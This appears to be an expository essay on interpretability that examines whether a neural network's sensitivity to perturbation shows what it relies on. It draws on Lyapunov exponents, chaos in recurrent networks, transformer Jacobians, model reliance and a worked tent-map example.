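# Does sensitivity to perturbation show what a neural network relies on? The case of amplifying and chaotic networks

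## The inference from sensitivity to use, and the terms needed to judge it

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a large function made of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers, transforms it and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit some task. Nobody writes down the procedure that emerges, so researchers have to work it out afterwards, often by changing something slightly and observing the effect. A perturbation is a deliberate change of this kind to an input, an activation, a weight or a generated text. The network's sensitivity is the size of the output change divided by the size of the perturbation. For very small perturbations, this ratio becomes the derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes as one number changes and the others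 stay fixed. The gradient is the list of derivatives for every input, which standard software computes all at once.

The inference at issue is that a recurrent network "uses" an input if slightly changing that input changes the output a lot. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word, and carries forward a set of activations, its hidden state, which mixes each new element with traces of the earlier ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) made this inference explicitly in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained three recurrent networks to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, computed the derivative of the score with respect to each number that encoded each word, and treated its absolute value as a measure of how much that number "contributes to the final decision". For "I hate the movie", all three networks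 gave "hate" a high score.

Instability could also explain a large response to a perturbation, since some networks magnify almost every small difference that enters them. If a nudge to "hate" moves the output a long way, but an equal nudge to "the" or to an arbitrary hidden unit would have moved it just as far, the response reflects the network's instability and shows nothing in particular about "hate". The result for "I hate the movie" is less open to this explanation because "hate" stood out from the other words in the sentence. A large response measured without such a comparison gives no evidence against instability.

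Chaos is the extreme form of such magnification. A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, and its activity stays within bounds, yet two runs that start almost identically separate at an exponential rate. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the gap grows while it is tiny. Because the activity is bounded, the gap stops growing once the runs differ about as much as two runs that started far apart. The chaos entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the familiar example of a storm in Texas that would not have arisen in an identical world without one Argentinian butterfly. Even a network that is not chaotic can make the inference from sensitivity to use unreliable. It only has to amplify the perturbation between the point where it is applied and the point where the researcher measures the result.

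Trained networks can behave this way. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) describes an experiment on an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent design with gates that control what the hidden state keeps) trained on a standard corpus of English text. With all inputs set to zero, the network ran from two starting states that differed by at most one ten-millionth in each component, and both runs showed the irregular, non-repeating behaviour typical of chaos. With real text as input, the sensitivity to the starting state disappeared, and the runs converged after about 70 steps. So one cannot assume that the rival explanation applies to every recurrent network, even one that is chaotic without input. Only the network's behaviour with text as input matters for understanding how it processes a sentence.

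### What "uses" can mean

The verb covers at least three claims, and it is easy to prove one and write down another.

One claim is counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input had been different. Perturbing the input tests this directly. Another is that the output carries information about the input, so that someone who saw only the output could guess the input better than chance. Information does not require dependence. A barometer reading carries information about a coming storm because air pressure drives both, but turning the dial by hand does not cause a storm. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through this example. The last claim is functional reliance, meaning that the network does its task worse when it loses the information in that input. If moving a comma shifts a sentiment network's score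 in the third decimal place but never changes its verdict, the score depends on the comma's position, but the network relies on it little or not at all.

In chaotic systems, later events can depend on earlier ones while carrying no information about them. Park (2023), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, points out that such systems are mixing, meaning that a bundle of nearby starting conditions eventually spreads over the whole range of states. A slight change anywhere can then lead to a large change anywhere else later on. Yet events far apart in time become probabilistically independent, so knowing that a butterfly flapped its wings does not improve a forecast of the weather much later. Park discusses the butterfly effect, not neural networks, and a network under steady input may never mix. If a network does mix, its late output can respond strongly to an early perturbation and still hold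 no usable trace of what the perturbation was.

Reliance has a formal measure. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, take a fixed model f that predicts an outcome Y from an input of interest X1 and the remaining inputs X2. They compute its expected loss (its average error, by whatever penalty suits the task) in the ordinary way. Then they compute it again with X1 taken from an independent second case while Y and X2 stay as they were. Model reliance is the ratio:

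model reliance = expected loss with X1 replaced ÷ expected loss with X1 intact

A value of 2 means the loss doubles when X1 becomes uninformative, and a value of 1 means no reliance. Values can fall below 1 when scrambling X1 lowers the loss, for example because the model treats X1 and Y as positively correlated when the true correlation is negative.

This can differ greatly from sensitivity. Let Y equal X1 plus independent noise of variance 1, and let the model output X1. Its derivative with respect to X1 is 1 everywhere. If X1 has variance 4 across the data, replacing it with an independent draw raises the expected squared error from 1 to 9, so model reliance is 9. If X1 has variance 0.04, the error rises only to 1.08, so model reliance is 1.08. The sensitivity is the same in both cases, but model reliance is higher in the first because X1 explains more of the variation in Y.

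Under this definition, amplifying an input that is statistically independent of Y and the other inputs does not raise model reliance, though it can produce a large derivative. If X1 is such an input, replacing its value with one from another case leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and Y unchanged, so the expected loss stays the same. Model reliance therefore equals 1 even for a model that amplifies X1 a millionfold, however badly that model performs.

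When X1 overlaps with X2, the swap produces combinations that may never occur in the data, and Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version of the measure that isolates what X1 adds beyond X2. The ratio also describes only one model, and their main concern is that many models can predict about equally well while relying on different inputs. Finding that this network relies on X1 therefore does not show that the task requires X1.

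Published work does not use these terms consistently. *Brain decoding from functional MRI using long short-term memory recurrent neural networks* (2018) reports a "sensitivity analysis" of an LSTM that identifies from brain scans which task a person is doing. The procedure set the signals of 90 functional brain networks to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in decoding accuracy for 40 test subjects. Despite its name, this analysis tests reliance, although zeros are a cruder replacement than values drawn from real data because they may have been rare in the model's training data.

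The argument from independence is weaker for signals inside a network, because internal signals are nearly always entangled with each other and replacing one can do harm simply by disrupting them. *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) addresses this in an image classifier by adding a matched control, a perturbation of the same size at the same place that does not carry the information in question. One copy of the network received an image, and another received the same image with a single property altered. The experimenters fed the recurrent signal from the altered run into the copy that had received the original and measured classification accuracy, then repeated this with the elements of the altered signal randomly shuffled. The importance score was the control accuracy minus the accuracy under the meaningful change, divided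 by the original accuracy, averaged over 1,000 images. If the network merely reacted badly to any disturbance of that size, the two accuracies would be about equal and the score would be near zero. The control makes this a much better test than perturbation alone, but it is imperfect because a network may amplify some directions of change more than others, and a shuffled signal points in a roughly random direction.

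### Sensitivity and attribution

Researchers use "attribution method" for any procedure that scores inputs for their part in an output, and many of these procedures start from the gradient. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, give the usual reason, which is that a point on a map *may* be relevant to the prediction if changing its value causes a large change in the output. Other writers often omit the "may". Mamalakis and colleagues use "attribution" only for the contribution of an input to the output, which has different units from sensitivity. If a network predicts rainfall in millimetres from temperature in degrees, sensitivity is measured in millimetres per degree and attribution in millimetres.

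Mamalakis and colleagues give the example Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2) at X1 = X2 = 0, where Y = 0 + 1 = 1. The derivative with respect to X1 is cos(0) = 1, and with respect to X2 it is −sin(0) = 0, so by sensitivity only X1 matters. But the X2 term contributes all of the output, so by attribution only X2 matters. They regard both answers as valuable, which seems right as long as neither is used in place of the other.

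Attribution measures a contribution relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. At X2 = 0, X2 contributes the full 1 relative to a baseline of π/2, where the cosine is 0, but nothing relative to 2π, where the cosine is 1, as it is at 0. Attribution also differs from reliance, which depends on how the inputs vary across the data and on what the model is supposed to predict.

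Sensitivity and use differed in the simplest of the three sentiment networks. Given "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", it had large derivatives only for the second clause, which on the saliency reading means it was ignoring "I hate the movie". Yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and when Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently answered positive. The negative classification therefore came from the clause with the small derivatives. This is one sentence in one network, but it is enough to refute the rule that low sensitivity means no reliance. Li and colleagues themselves say that first derivatives may not suffice for highly nonlinear cases. *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms* (2017) first states that the size of the gradient "determines the importance" of each input, then reports that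 this is a bad approximation for LSTMs and instead deletes stretches of the heart recording.

### The case for the inference, and sensitive causation

The best defence of the inference from sensitivity to use comes from the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances of interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for such an intervention. It must alone fix the value of X, affect Y only through X, not be caused by anything that affects Y by another route, and leave Y's other causes unchanged. These conditions are hard to meet in medical trials, because giving a patient a pill can aid recovery through the patient's expectations even when the drug does nothing. A researcher who edits one number in a network and reruns it with everything else identical meets them almost perfectly. If the output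 changes, the edited number was causally relevant to it, and no hidden confounder can undermine that conclusion. Activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another run, rests on the same reasoning.

On this account, a null result establishes less than a positive one, because an unchanged output does not prove that a component does nothing. X may act on Y both directly and through an intermediate Z, and if the two effects cancel exactly, no intervention on X alone will change Y. X is still a direct cause of Y, which can be shown by holding Z fixed and changing X again.

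The defence establishes counterfactual dependence, but in a strongly amplifying network the output depends counterfactually on almost every word and hidden unit, so passing the test doesn't distinguish any of them. Whether this dependence amounts to causation in a chaotic system is also disputed. A later version of *Causation Beyond Manipulation* argues that accounts of causation give dramatically different answers about what causes what in chaotic systems, and that it is indeterminate whether the flap "causes" the tornado. Even if the interventionist is right about causation, we can still ask how much the causal claim tells us about what the network relies on.

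Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail under modest changes to the background. This differs from "sensitivity" as a ratio of output change to perturbation. An amplifier with the volume up has high sensitivity in the ratio sense, but its effect on the sound is highly dependable. Woodward takes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who writes a strong letter of recommendation. The candidate gets a job that would have gone to somebody else, who then moves elsewhere. As a result, people meet and marry differently, and children are born, and eventually die, who would otherwise never have existed. Their deaths depend counterfactually on the letter, but that dependence would have disappeared if a great-grandfather had left a bar slightly earlier. The claim that shooting someone through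 the heart at close range caused their death is much less sensitive, because hardly any ordinary change in the circumstances would save the victim.

Woodward accepts that the letter is a cause, but objects that a relation of this kind explains little and gives hardly any control. A poisoner who does not know the victim's diet or medical condition does better with a poison that works in most conditions than with one that needs special circumstances, even if the second would be deadlier in those circumstances. An interpretability researcher is in a similar position, because they usually want to know what a network uses in order to predict or change its behaviour on untried inputs.

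Woodward accepts that human interests help decide which changes to the background count as modest, but he holds that once someone has specified the changes, whether the dependence survives them is a fact about the world. This is easy to check in a network by rephrasing the sentence or moving the comma, applying the same nudge, and seeing whether the output moves the same way.

A claim's robustness also depends on its wording because, as Woodward notes, coarse claims hold under more changes than precise ones. If the network is chaotic, the claim "A nudge to this word changes the output somehow" will hold in nearly every context, so it is robust by Woodward's test. But it is uninformative, because it is also true of every other word. "A nudge to this word turns the verdict from negative to positive" would be more informative, but in a chaotic network it is the claim most likely to fail when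 the comma moves.

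## How small differences grow in recurrent and deep networks

Given a network's weights and input, researchers can calculate how much it will amplify a small perturbation. They work out how each step changes the perturbation, then multiply these effects together. Chaos is only one of several ways a small perturbation can grow large.

### The Jacobian product

A simple recurrent network computes its next hidden state by the rule

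h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

Here h(t) is the list of activations of the N hidden units at step t, and x(t) is the input at that step, such as the numbers that encode one word. The matrix W contains the weights between hidden units, and U contains the weights from the input to the hidden units. The function f transforms each unit's summed input separately. A common choice is tanh, which has a slope of 1 at zero and flattens towards −1 and 1.

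Suppose the network runs twice on the same input, and the second run starts from a state that differs from the first by a small amount δ(0). At step t the states differ by δ(t), so the weighted sums differ by W δ(t). The function f multiplies a small change in a unit's sum by the slope of f at that point. If D(t) is the matrix with these slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the next difference is

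δ(t+1) ≈ D(t) W δ(t) = J(t) δ(t)

The matrix J(t) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that tells how a small change in one state alters the next. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i at the next step per unit of change in unit j now. Applying the rule T times gives

δ(T) ≈ J(T−1) ⋯ J(1) J(0) δ(0)

The approximation becomes exact as δ(0) shrinks to zero. Both runs receive the same input, so it cancels in the subtraction, but it still affects the result because it helps determine the sums and therefore the slopes. If a researcher changes the first word instead of the starting state, the difference after one step is D(0) U times the change in the word, and the remaining Jacobians act on it as before.

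Gradients contain the same product of Jacobians. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* that backpropagation multiplies error gradients by the transposes of these Jacobians (the same matrices with rows and columns swapped). So when Li and colleagues took the derivative of a sentiment score with respect to an early word, the result included the Jacobian of every later step, and growth at any of those steps could have raised the word's saliency.

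### Lyapunov exponents and how to compute them

In terms of this product, the largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) ln( |δ(T)| / |δ(0)| )

The vertical bars stand for length. The difference has to be infinitesimal because a finite gap between chaotic runs eventually stops growing, which would make the formula give zero. Almost every starting direction gives the same result, because a random δ(0) nearly always has some component along the direction that grows fastest, and after enough steps that component is much larger than the rest.

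Over 50 steps, an exponent of 0.1 per step multiplies a difference by e⁵, or about 148. Doubling the exponent to 0.2 squares that factor, to about 22,000. An exponent of −0.1 divides the difference by about 148 over the same 50 steps. At 0.1 per step, a difference of one ten-millionth would grow to about 1 after some 160 steps if nothing stopped it earlier.

A network with N hidden units has N exponents, one for each independent direction in which its states can differ. Together they form its Lyapunov spectrum. Multiplying out the Jacobians and inspecting the product fails in practice, because all the columns swing round towards the fastest-growing direction until the computer can no longer tell them apart. The standard algorithm avoids this by straightening the directions as it goes:

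1. Run the network on its input for a while, so that the effects of an arbitrary starting state fade.
2. Choose N perpendicular directions of length 1 and store them as the columns of a matrix Q. The identity matrix will do.
3. Advance the network by one step, compute the Jacobian J of that step, and multiply to get JQ. Its columns are the N differences after one step, and in general they are no longer perpendicular or of length 1.
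4. Split JQ into a new Q, whose columns are again perpendicular and of length 1, and a matrix R that has zeros below its diagonal and positive numbers on it. This is the QR decomposition that gives the algorithm its name.
5. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total for that direction, and go back to step 3 with the new Q.
6. After T rounds, divide each total by T.

The first diagonal entry of R is the factor by which the first direction stretched. The second entry is the stretch of the second direction, measured at right angles to the first, so the product of the two is the factor by which a small area grew. Areas grow at a rate equal to the sum of the two largest exponents. Since the first average converges to the largest exponent, the second average must converge to the second largest. The same reasoning with volumes gives the remaining exponents.

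Vogt and colleagues estimated Lyapunov exponents for LSTMs that predicted the next character of *War and Peace*, using ten input sequences of 100 steps each. The estimates had nearly stopped changing by the hundredth step, and the whole computation took about 4% of the time needed to train the network. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to omit the exponents when reporting a recurrent network's sensitivities.

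### Chaos in random networks

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed in 1988 that large networks can be chaotic without training or special design. Their model connects N tanh units with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N, where the gain g sets the overall strength of the connections. The model runs in continuous time, and a leak pulls each unit back towards zero. The leak's time constant is the unit of time.

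The network's behaviour changes at g = 1. When all units are near zero, tanh has a slope of 1, so it passes signals on at full strength. The connections then feed back the pattern of activity they reinforce most with strength g, while the leak reduces it with strength 1. If g is below 1, the leak is stronger and all activity dies out. If g is above 1, activity grows until tanh flattens and limits it. In an infinitely large network with g above 1, chaos is the only stable outcome.

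Just above g = 1 this chaos is weak. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2023), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, give a largest exponent of about 0.03 per time constant at g ≈ 1.36 and about 0.116 at g ≈ 2.03. Over 50 time constants, a small difference would grow about 4.5-fold in the first network and about 330-fold in the second. Knowing only that a network is chaotic is therefore little help in estimating how far a particular nudge has grown by the time of measurement. The gradual onset also depends on the transfer function. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, studied other functions that level off as tanh does, and found that chaos starts abruptly when the function's slope has a local minimum at zero.

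Engelken and colleagues computed the full spectrum of exponents, because the largest one alone does not show how many directions are unstable. They used the spectrum to derive the entropy rate and the attractor dimension. The entropy rate is the sum of the positive exponents, and it measures how fast differences too small to observe grow into observable ones. The attractor dimension is roughly the number of dimensions that the long-run activity occupies. To calculate it, one adds the exponents from the largest down and counts how many can be included before the total becomes negative. The next exponent counts as a fraction, equal to the share of it that would bring the total to exactly zero. For exponents of 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.4, the entropy rate is 0.2. The first three sum to 0.1, and a quarter of the fourth cancels that sum, so the dimension is 3.25.

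In the random networks, the attractor dimension never reached 10% of N. Both quantities rose and then fell as the gain g increased, even though the largest exponent kept rising. At high gain, most units sit on the flat parts of tanh, where the slope is almost zero, so they pass on almost none of a difference in their input. Fewer directions are then unstable, but differences grow faster along the most unstable one.

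By a standard measure, the most unstable direction involved about a third of the units at any moment, and the set of units changed over time. A nudge to almost any single unit therefore has some component along this direction and ends up growing at the same rate, whatever that unit contributes to a task. Engelken and colleagues interpret the entropy rate with similar caution. If the microscopic state contains a relevant signal, a high entropy rate makes that signal accessible sooner, but if it contains only noise, the network amplifies the noise, and the exponents are the same in both cases.

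### Input can suppress chaos

All of these networks ran without input, whereas a sentiment classifier is used with input. In *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009) added an oscillating input to a random network of 1,000 units with g = 1.5. Each unit received the same oscillation at a random phase. Without input the network was chaotic. A weak input at 4 cycles per second (amplitude 0.04) added a regular oscillation on top of the chaos. At amplitude 0.2 the chaos disappeared, and every unit's activity repeated at exactly the input's frequency.

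The amplitude needed to remove the chaos depended on the input's frequency. An amplitude of 0.2 was enough only between about 3 and 7 cycles per second, while 20 cycles per second required 0.44. Rajan and colleagues also separated the activity that followed the input from the chaotic remainder. The activity that followed the input grew steadily with the input's strength and showed no kink where the chaos ended, so measuring it alone would not have shown whether the network was chaotic.

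Engelken and colleagues give two reasons why fluctuating input has this effect. It pushes more units onto the flat parts of tanh, where they pass on little of any difference. It also makes successive Jacobians less alike, so a direction that grows at one moment is less likely to keep growing at the next. In their simulations, stronger input noise steadily lowered the largest exponent, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension, and sufficiently strong noise brought the entropy rate to zero. Both runs in each comparison received the same noise. Independent noise would keep pushing them apart, so their separation would no longer measure only how the network changes an initial difference.

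*Optimal Sequence Memory in Driven Random Networks* (2018) derives the exact condition under which a network with time-varying input becomes chaotic. Chaos begins at a much larger coupling strength than local stability analysis predicts. At coupling strengths between the two, small differences can grow locally even though the network is not chaotic.

Input may fail to suppress chaos if it reaches too few units. In *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, Takasu and Aoyagi (2024) gave input to only a fraction of the units. At g = 3, strong enough input to 60% of the units brought the largest Lyapunov exponent below zero, but with input to 40% the exponent stayed positive at every strength they plotted. They proved that below a critical fraction, no input is strong enough to remove the chaos. That fraction depends only on how chaotic the network is without input,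 and is about 7% at g = 1.5.

An exponent therefore describes a network together with its input, which is why the LSTM in section 1 could behave chaotically on zeros but not on real text. Vogt and colleagues add that all input sequences drawn from the same stable source share the same exponents in the long run. A researcher therefore needs to measure the exponent on text of the kind the network reads, but not again for every sentence.

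### Growth without chaos

A network can also amplify a difference strongly even when all its Lyapunov exponents are negative. For example, two hidden units near zero, where tanh has a slope of 1, could have a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) at every step. Each unit keeps half of its own value, and the second also feeds the first with a weight of 10. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn, and both eigenvalues here are 0.5. The largest Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so every difference eventually dies out.

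A difference of 1 in the second unit nevertheless becomes (10, 0.5) after one step, which is about ten times as long. This is how it continues:

| Steps | Difference in unit 1 | Difference in unit 2 | Average log growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.004 | −0.06 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | −0.39 |

The difference stays above its original size for seven steps. A difference of 1 in the first unit halves at every step. An experimenter who nudged each unit separately and measured the state two steps later would find the second unit 40 times as influential as the first. After 20 steps, the effect of either nudge would be too small to notice.

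This kind of matrix is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues determine its long-run behavior, but growth over a limited number of steps depends on its singular values. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector in one step. Here it is 10.02, about twenty times the eigenvalues. Any network that passes signals along a chain, with one group of units driving the next, has some of this structure.

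At the mildly chaotic gain of 1.36, a difference takes about 77 time constants to grow tenfold, while in this stable pair of units it grows tenfold in one step. An experimenter needs to know how much a perturbation grows before it reaches the place of measurement, and the long-run exponent can be a poor guide to that.

### When the size of the perturbation matters

Lyapunov exponents describe infinitesimal differences, but real interventions, such as swapping a word or silencing a unit, are larger. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, found a class of networks in which small and large perturbations have opposite effects. They simulated a simple model of cortical circuits in which randomly connected neurons inhibit each other. Each neuron accumulates input until it reaches a threshold, then fires a spike and resets. Every Lyapunov exponent was negative except the zero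 exponent that corresponds to a shift in time, so two runs that differed by a tiny amount converged.

They then deleted a single spike. The neurons it would have reached received slightly less inhibition, so some fired earlier. Those spikes changed the timing of others, and the states of the two runs diverged exponentially. The rate of divergence was about 0.9 times the number of input spikes each neuron receives per second. With 1,000 inputs per neuron, each firing ten times a second, the difference grows by a factor of e about every 0.11 milliseconds.

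Monteforte and Wolf explain this with "flux tubes", narrow tubes of states that each surround a trajectory of the network. A perturbation dies out if it leaves the network inside its tube, but otherwise it moves the network into a neighbouring tube that leads to different states. The chance that a random perturbation of size ε makes the perturbed and unperturbed runs diverge is 1 − exp(−ε/r), where r is the typical radius of a tube. The tubes become thinner as the network grows, so in a very large network even tiny perturbations push it out of its tube.

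Deleting the spike barely changed the network's overall firing rate. The rate rose briefly, and one extra spike made up for the missing one. The exact spike times, however, were extremely sensitive to the deletion. A claim about sensitivity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the output measured and the size of the perturbation.

Spiking neurons have hard thresholds and smooth units do not, so the tubes may not carry over to ordinary artificial networks. The size of a perturbation still matters in these networks, however. Engelken and colleagues mention that trained networks of smooth units often have several stable patterns of activity. In such a network, a small perturbation fades, while a larger one can permanently switch the network to a different pattern. Language models also make discrete choices when they pick the next word, and a later section covers how generated texts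 diverge.

### From time steps to layers

A feedforward network has layers instead of time steps, but the mathematics is nearly the same. The layer number replaces t, each layer has its own weights, and the product of the layer Jacobians determines how a small difference in the input affects the last layer.

Poole and colleagues, and Schoenholz and colleagues, applied this idea in 2016 to very wide networks with random weights. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, summarises their results with a single number:

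χ = σ² × average of f′(a)²

Here σ² is the variance of the weights, scaled for the width of the layer, and the average is over the summed inputs a to typical units. The number χ is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference. If χ is below 1, similar inputs become more alike with each layer, until the network responds to them in the same way. If χ is above 1, they separate, as in a chaotic system. With χ = 1.21, for example, the length of a difference grows by 10% per layer, or by a factor of about 117 over 50 layers.

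Schoenholz and colleagues showed that signals can travel through many layers only when χ is close to 1, so very deep networks of this kind are trainable only near the boundary between order and chaos. Later work used this result to train convolutional networks of 10,000 layers. These results describe networks with random weights before training, and training can change how signals travel through them.

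Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector, and each layer adds an update to that vector. Part of the update comes from self-attention, which mixes in information from other tokens. According to Farid, such models have between 6 and about 100 layers, so the limit in the definition of the Lyapunov exponent does not exist for them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, therefore use finite-time exponents:

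finite-time exponent = (1/T) ln s

Here T is the number of layers between the perturbation and the output, and s is a singular value of the Jacobian across all those layers. The choice of T can matter a lot. In the two-unit example, average growth was 2.30 after one step and negative after eight. A finite-time exponent also depends on the input. Farid reports that Storm and colleagues (2023) mapped these exponents for trained classifiers and found ridges of high values along the borders between classes. A high value in such a classifier may mean only that the input is close to a border.

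Looped transformers apply the same layer repeatedly, so they fall between recurrent networks and ordinary transformers. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied how normalisation affects them. Normalisation rescales every token's vector to a standard length after each pass. If the vector was long, rescaling shrinks any difference in proportion. Tomihari and Karakida proved an upper limit on the Jacobian's largest singular value that falls as the length before rescaling rises. In their experiments, normalisation lowered the largest exponent, and the best-performing models had exponents close to zero. This correlation within one family of architectures does not establish that ordinary transformers also have exponents near zero.

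Farid directly measured ordinary transformers from Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. One model had 6 layers and the other had 12, and both were tested on eight prompts of 16 tokens each. For every layer, Farid computed the largest singular value of its Jacobian and discounted the general growth of the vectors from layer to layer. On this measure, training made the layers much more expansive. The average exponent per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the 6-layer model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the 12-layer model.

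The stack as a whole changed far less. Its finite-time exponent per layer, calculated without the discount, rose from 0.87 to a little over 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. This is because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most, and training increased this mismatch. In the trained 12-layer model, the logarithm of the total stretch was only 22% of what it would have been if these directions had aligned perfectly.

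Multiplied over all layers, these figures mean that a small difference in the worst possible direction grows roughly a thousandfold in either trained model. Multiplying the separate maximum growth factors of the 12 layers would have given a factor above ten trillion, so layer-by-layer exponents can greatly overstate how much a perturbation grows. Even the thousandfold figure overstates the effect on the output, because part of the growth comes from vectors getting longer overall, and the model normalises their length before producing a word. Both models are tiny by current standards and the prompts were short, so the numbers may not hold for larger systems.

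The worst direction is also atypical. Ostrow and colleagues compared how strongly the final layers of four open language models respond to equally small changes in different directions. Changes along the directions in which the models' activations naturally vary most had a much larger effect than changes in random directions. This supports the doubt raised in section 1 about shuffled control perturbations, which point in roughly random directions. A control taken from another direction of natural variation would be a stricter comparison.

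## What a large response does and does not imply, mathematically

A network can respond far more strongly to an input it barely uses than to the input that decides its answer. A small artificial example shows this with exact numbers. Let the output be

y = s + 0.01 (x_T − 0.5)

Here s is the task cue, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the task is to report its sign. The other term comes from an irrelevant input u, which is independent of s and uniform on [0, 1]. Applying the tent map to u 20 times gives x_T. The tent map doubles a number that is at most one half and turns any larger number x into 2(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. Doubling stretches small differences and the second rule keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the map is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, about 0.69, per step.

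Each application multiplies the derivative by 2 or −2, so after 20 applications the derivative of x_T with respect to u has magnitude 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The derivative of y with respect to u has magnitude 0.01 times that, about 10,486, and the derivative of y with respect to s is 1. Ranking the inputs by gradient would put u about ten thousand times above the cue, s.

Yet u hardly affects the output. The tent map stretches each half of the interval evenly over the whole interval, so x_T is uniform like u and has a variance of 1/12. Because x_T is multiplied by 0.01, it contributes 0.01²/12, or about 0.0000083, to the variance of y, while s contributes 1. The term with x_T never exceeds 0.005 in size, so the sign of y always equals s. Fisher and colleagues' measure, model reliance, leads to the same conclusion. If the loss is the squared difference between y and the true cue, giving the model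 a random s raises the expected loss from 0.0000083 to about 2, a ratio of about 240,000, while giving it a random u leaves it unchanged, a ratio of exactly 1.

The ranking by sensitivity also reverses as the perturbation grows. The table treats s as a number that can vary continuously.

| Size of perturbation, up to | Largest change in y from u | Largest change in y from s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.00105 | 0.0000001 |
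| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Plotted against u, x_T is a zigzag of about a million straight segments, each less than a millionth wide. A perturbation that stays within one segment is fully amplified. A larger one spans rising and falling segments that offset each other, so it changes y by at most 0.01. Moving u by exactly 1/524,288, the width of one rise and one fall, returns x_T to the same value and leaves y unchanged. The response to s is not capped at 0.01, and flipping the cue from +1 to −1 moves y by 2.

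### Dependence on which feature?

A defender of the inference from sensitivity to use can correctly reply that y depends on u. In binary, the tent map drops the first digit of a number and, if that digit was 1, flips all the others. After 20 applications, the digits of u from the 21st onwards remain, all flipped if the 20th was 1. The gradient therefore reflects a real dependence of y on the fine digits of u, and u is a cause of y on the interventionist account.

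But the reply doesn't specify which feature of u matters. The tent map sends u and 1 − u to the same value; for example, 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6. The output therefore carries no information about whether u is above one half. It also carries no information about any of the other first 20 binary digits of u, because each value of x_T could have come from about a million equally likely values of u, spread evenly over the whole range.

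Suppose u were the loudness of a recording. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 would leave this network's output unchanged, so saying "the network uses loudness" would be misleading, because it suggests that the network treats loud recordings differently from quiet ones. The large derivative shows that some feature of u affects y but does not identify that feature, which here is not what people mean by loudness.

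A network can also amplify u just as strongly and rely on it completely. Suppose the task were to report whether the 20th and 21st binary digits of u differ. They differ exactly when x_T is above one half, so a network that applied the same 20 steps to u and output x_T would solve the task perfectly. Its derivative with respect to u would have size 2²⁰ everywhere, and replacing u with a random value would lower its accuracy from 100% to 50%.

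### What an average derivative can establish

Low sensitivity is more informative, provided that it is low on average over the whole range of an input. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved a bound that connects derivatives to a variable's total share of the output variance. For independent inputs, this share is

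total share = ½ × average of (output change when the input is redrawn)² ÷ D

where D is the total variance of the output. The word "total" means that the share includes effects the input has only in combination with others. For an input that is uniform on [0, 1], the bound is

total share ≤ average squared derivative ÷ (π² D)

The proof separates out the part of the function that depends on the input in question. This part averages to zero as that input varies, so it must cross zero somewhere, and it can only get far from zero if it has a slope. By a classical inequality, its average square is at most 1/π² times the average square of its slope. Averaging over the other inputs gives the bound. The constant cannot be improved, because half a wave of a sine curve, from peak to trough, reaches it.

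A large derivative does not imply a large share, because a function can be steep everywhere and still stay within a small range if it keeps reversing, as the tent map does. The average squared derivative with respect to u is 0.0001 × 2⁴⁰, or about 110 million. Dividing by π² gives an upper bound of about 11 million on the share, but the true share is 0.0000083. The bound is more than a trillion times too high, and it is useless here because no share can exceed 1. If u had entered the output directly, without the tent map, the bound would have been 0.0000101, only 22% above the true share. Each application of the map quadruples the bound without changing the share.

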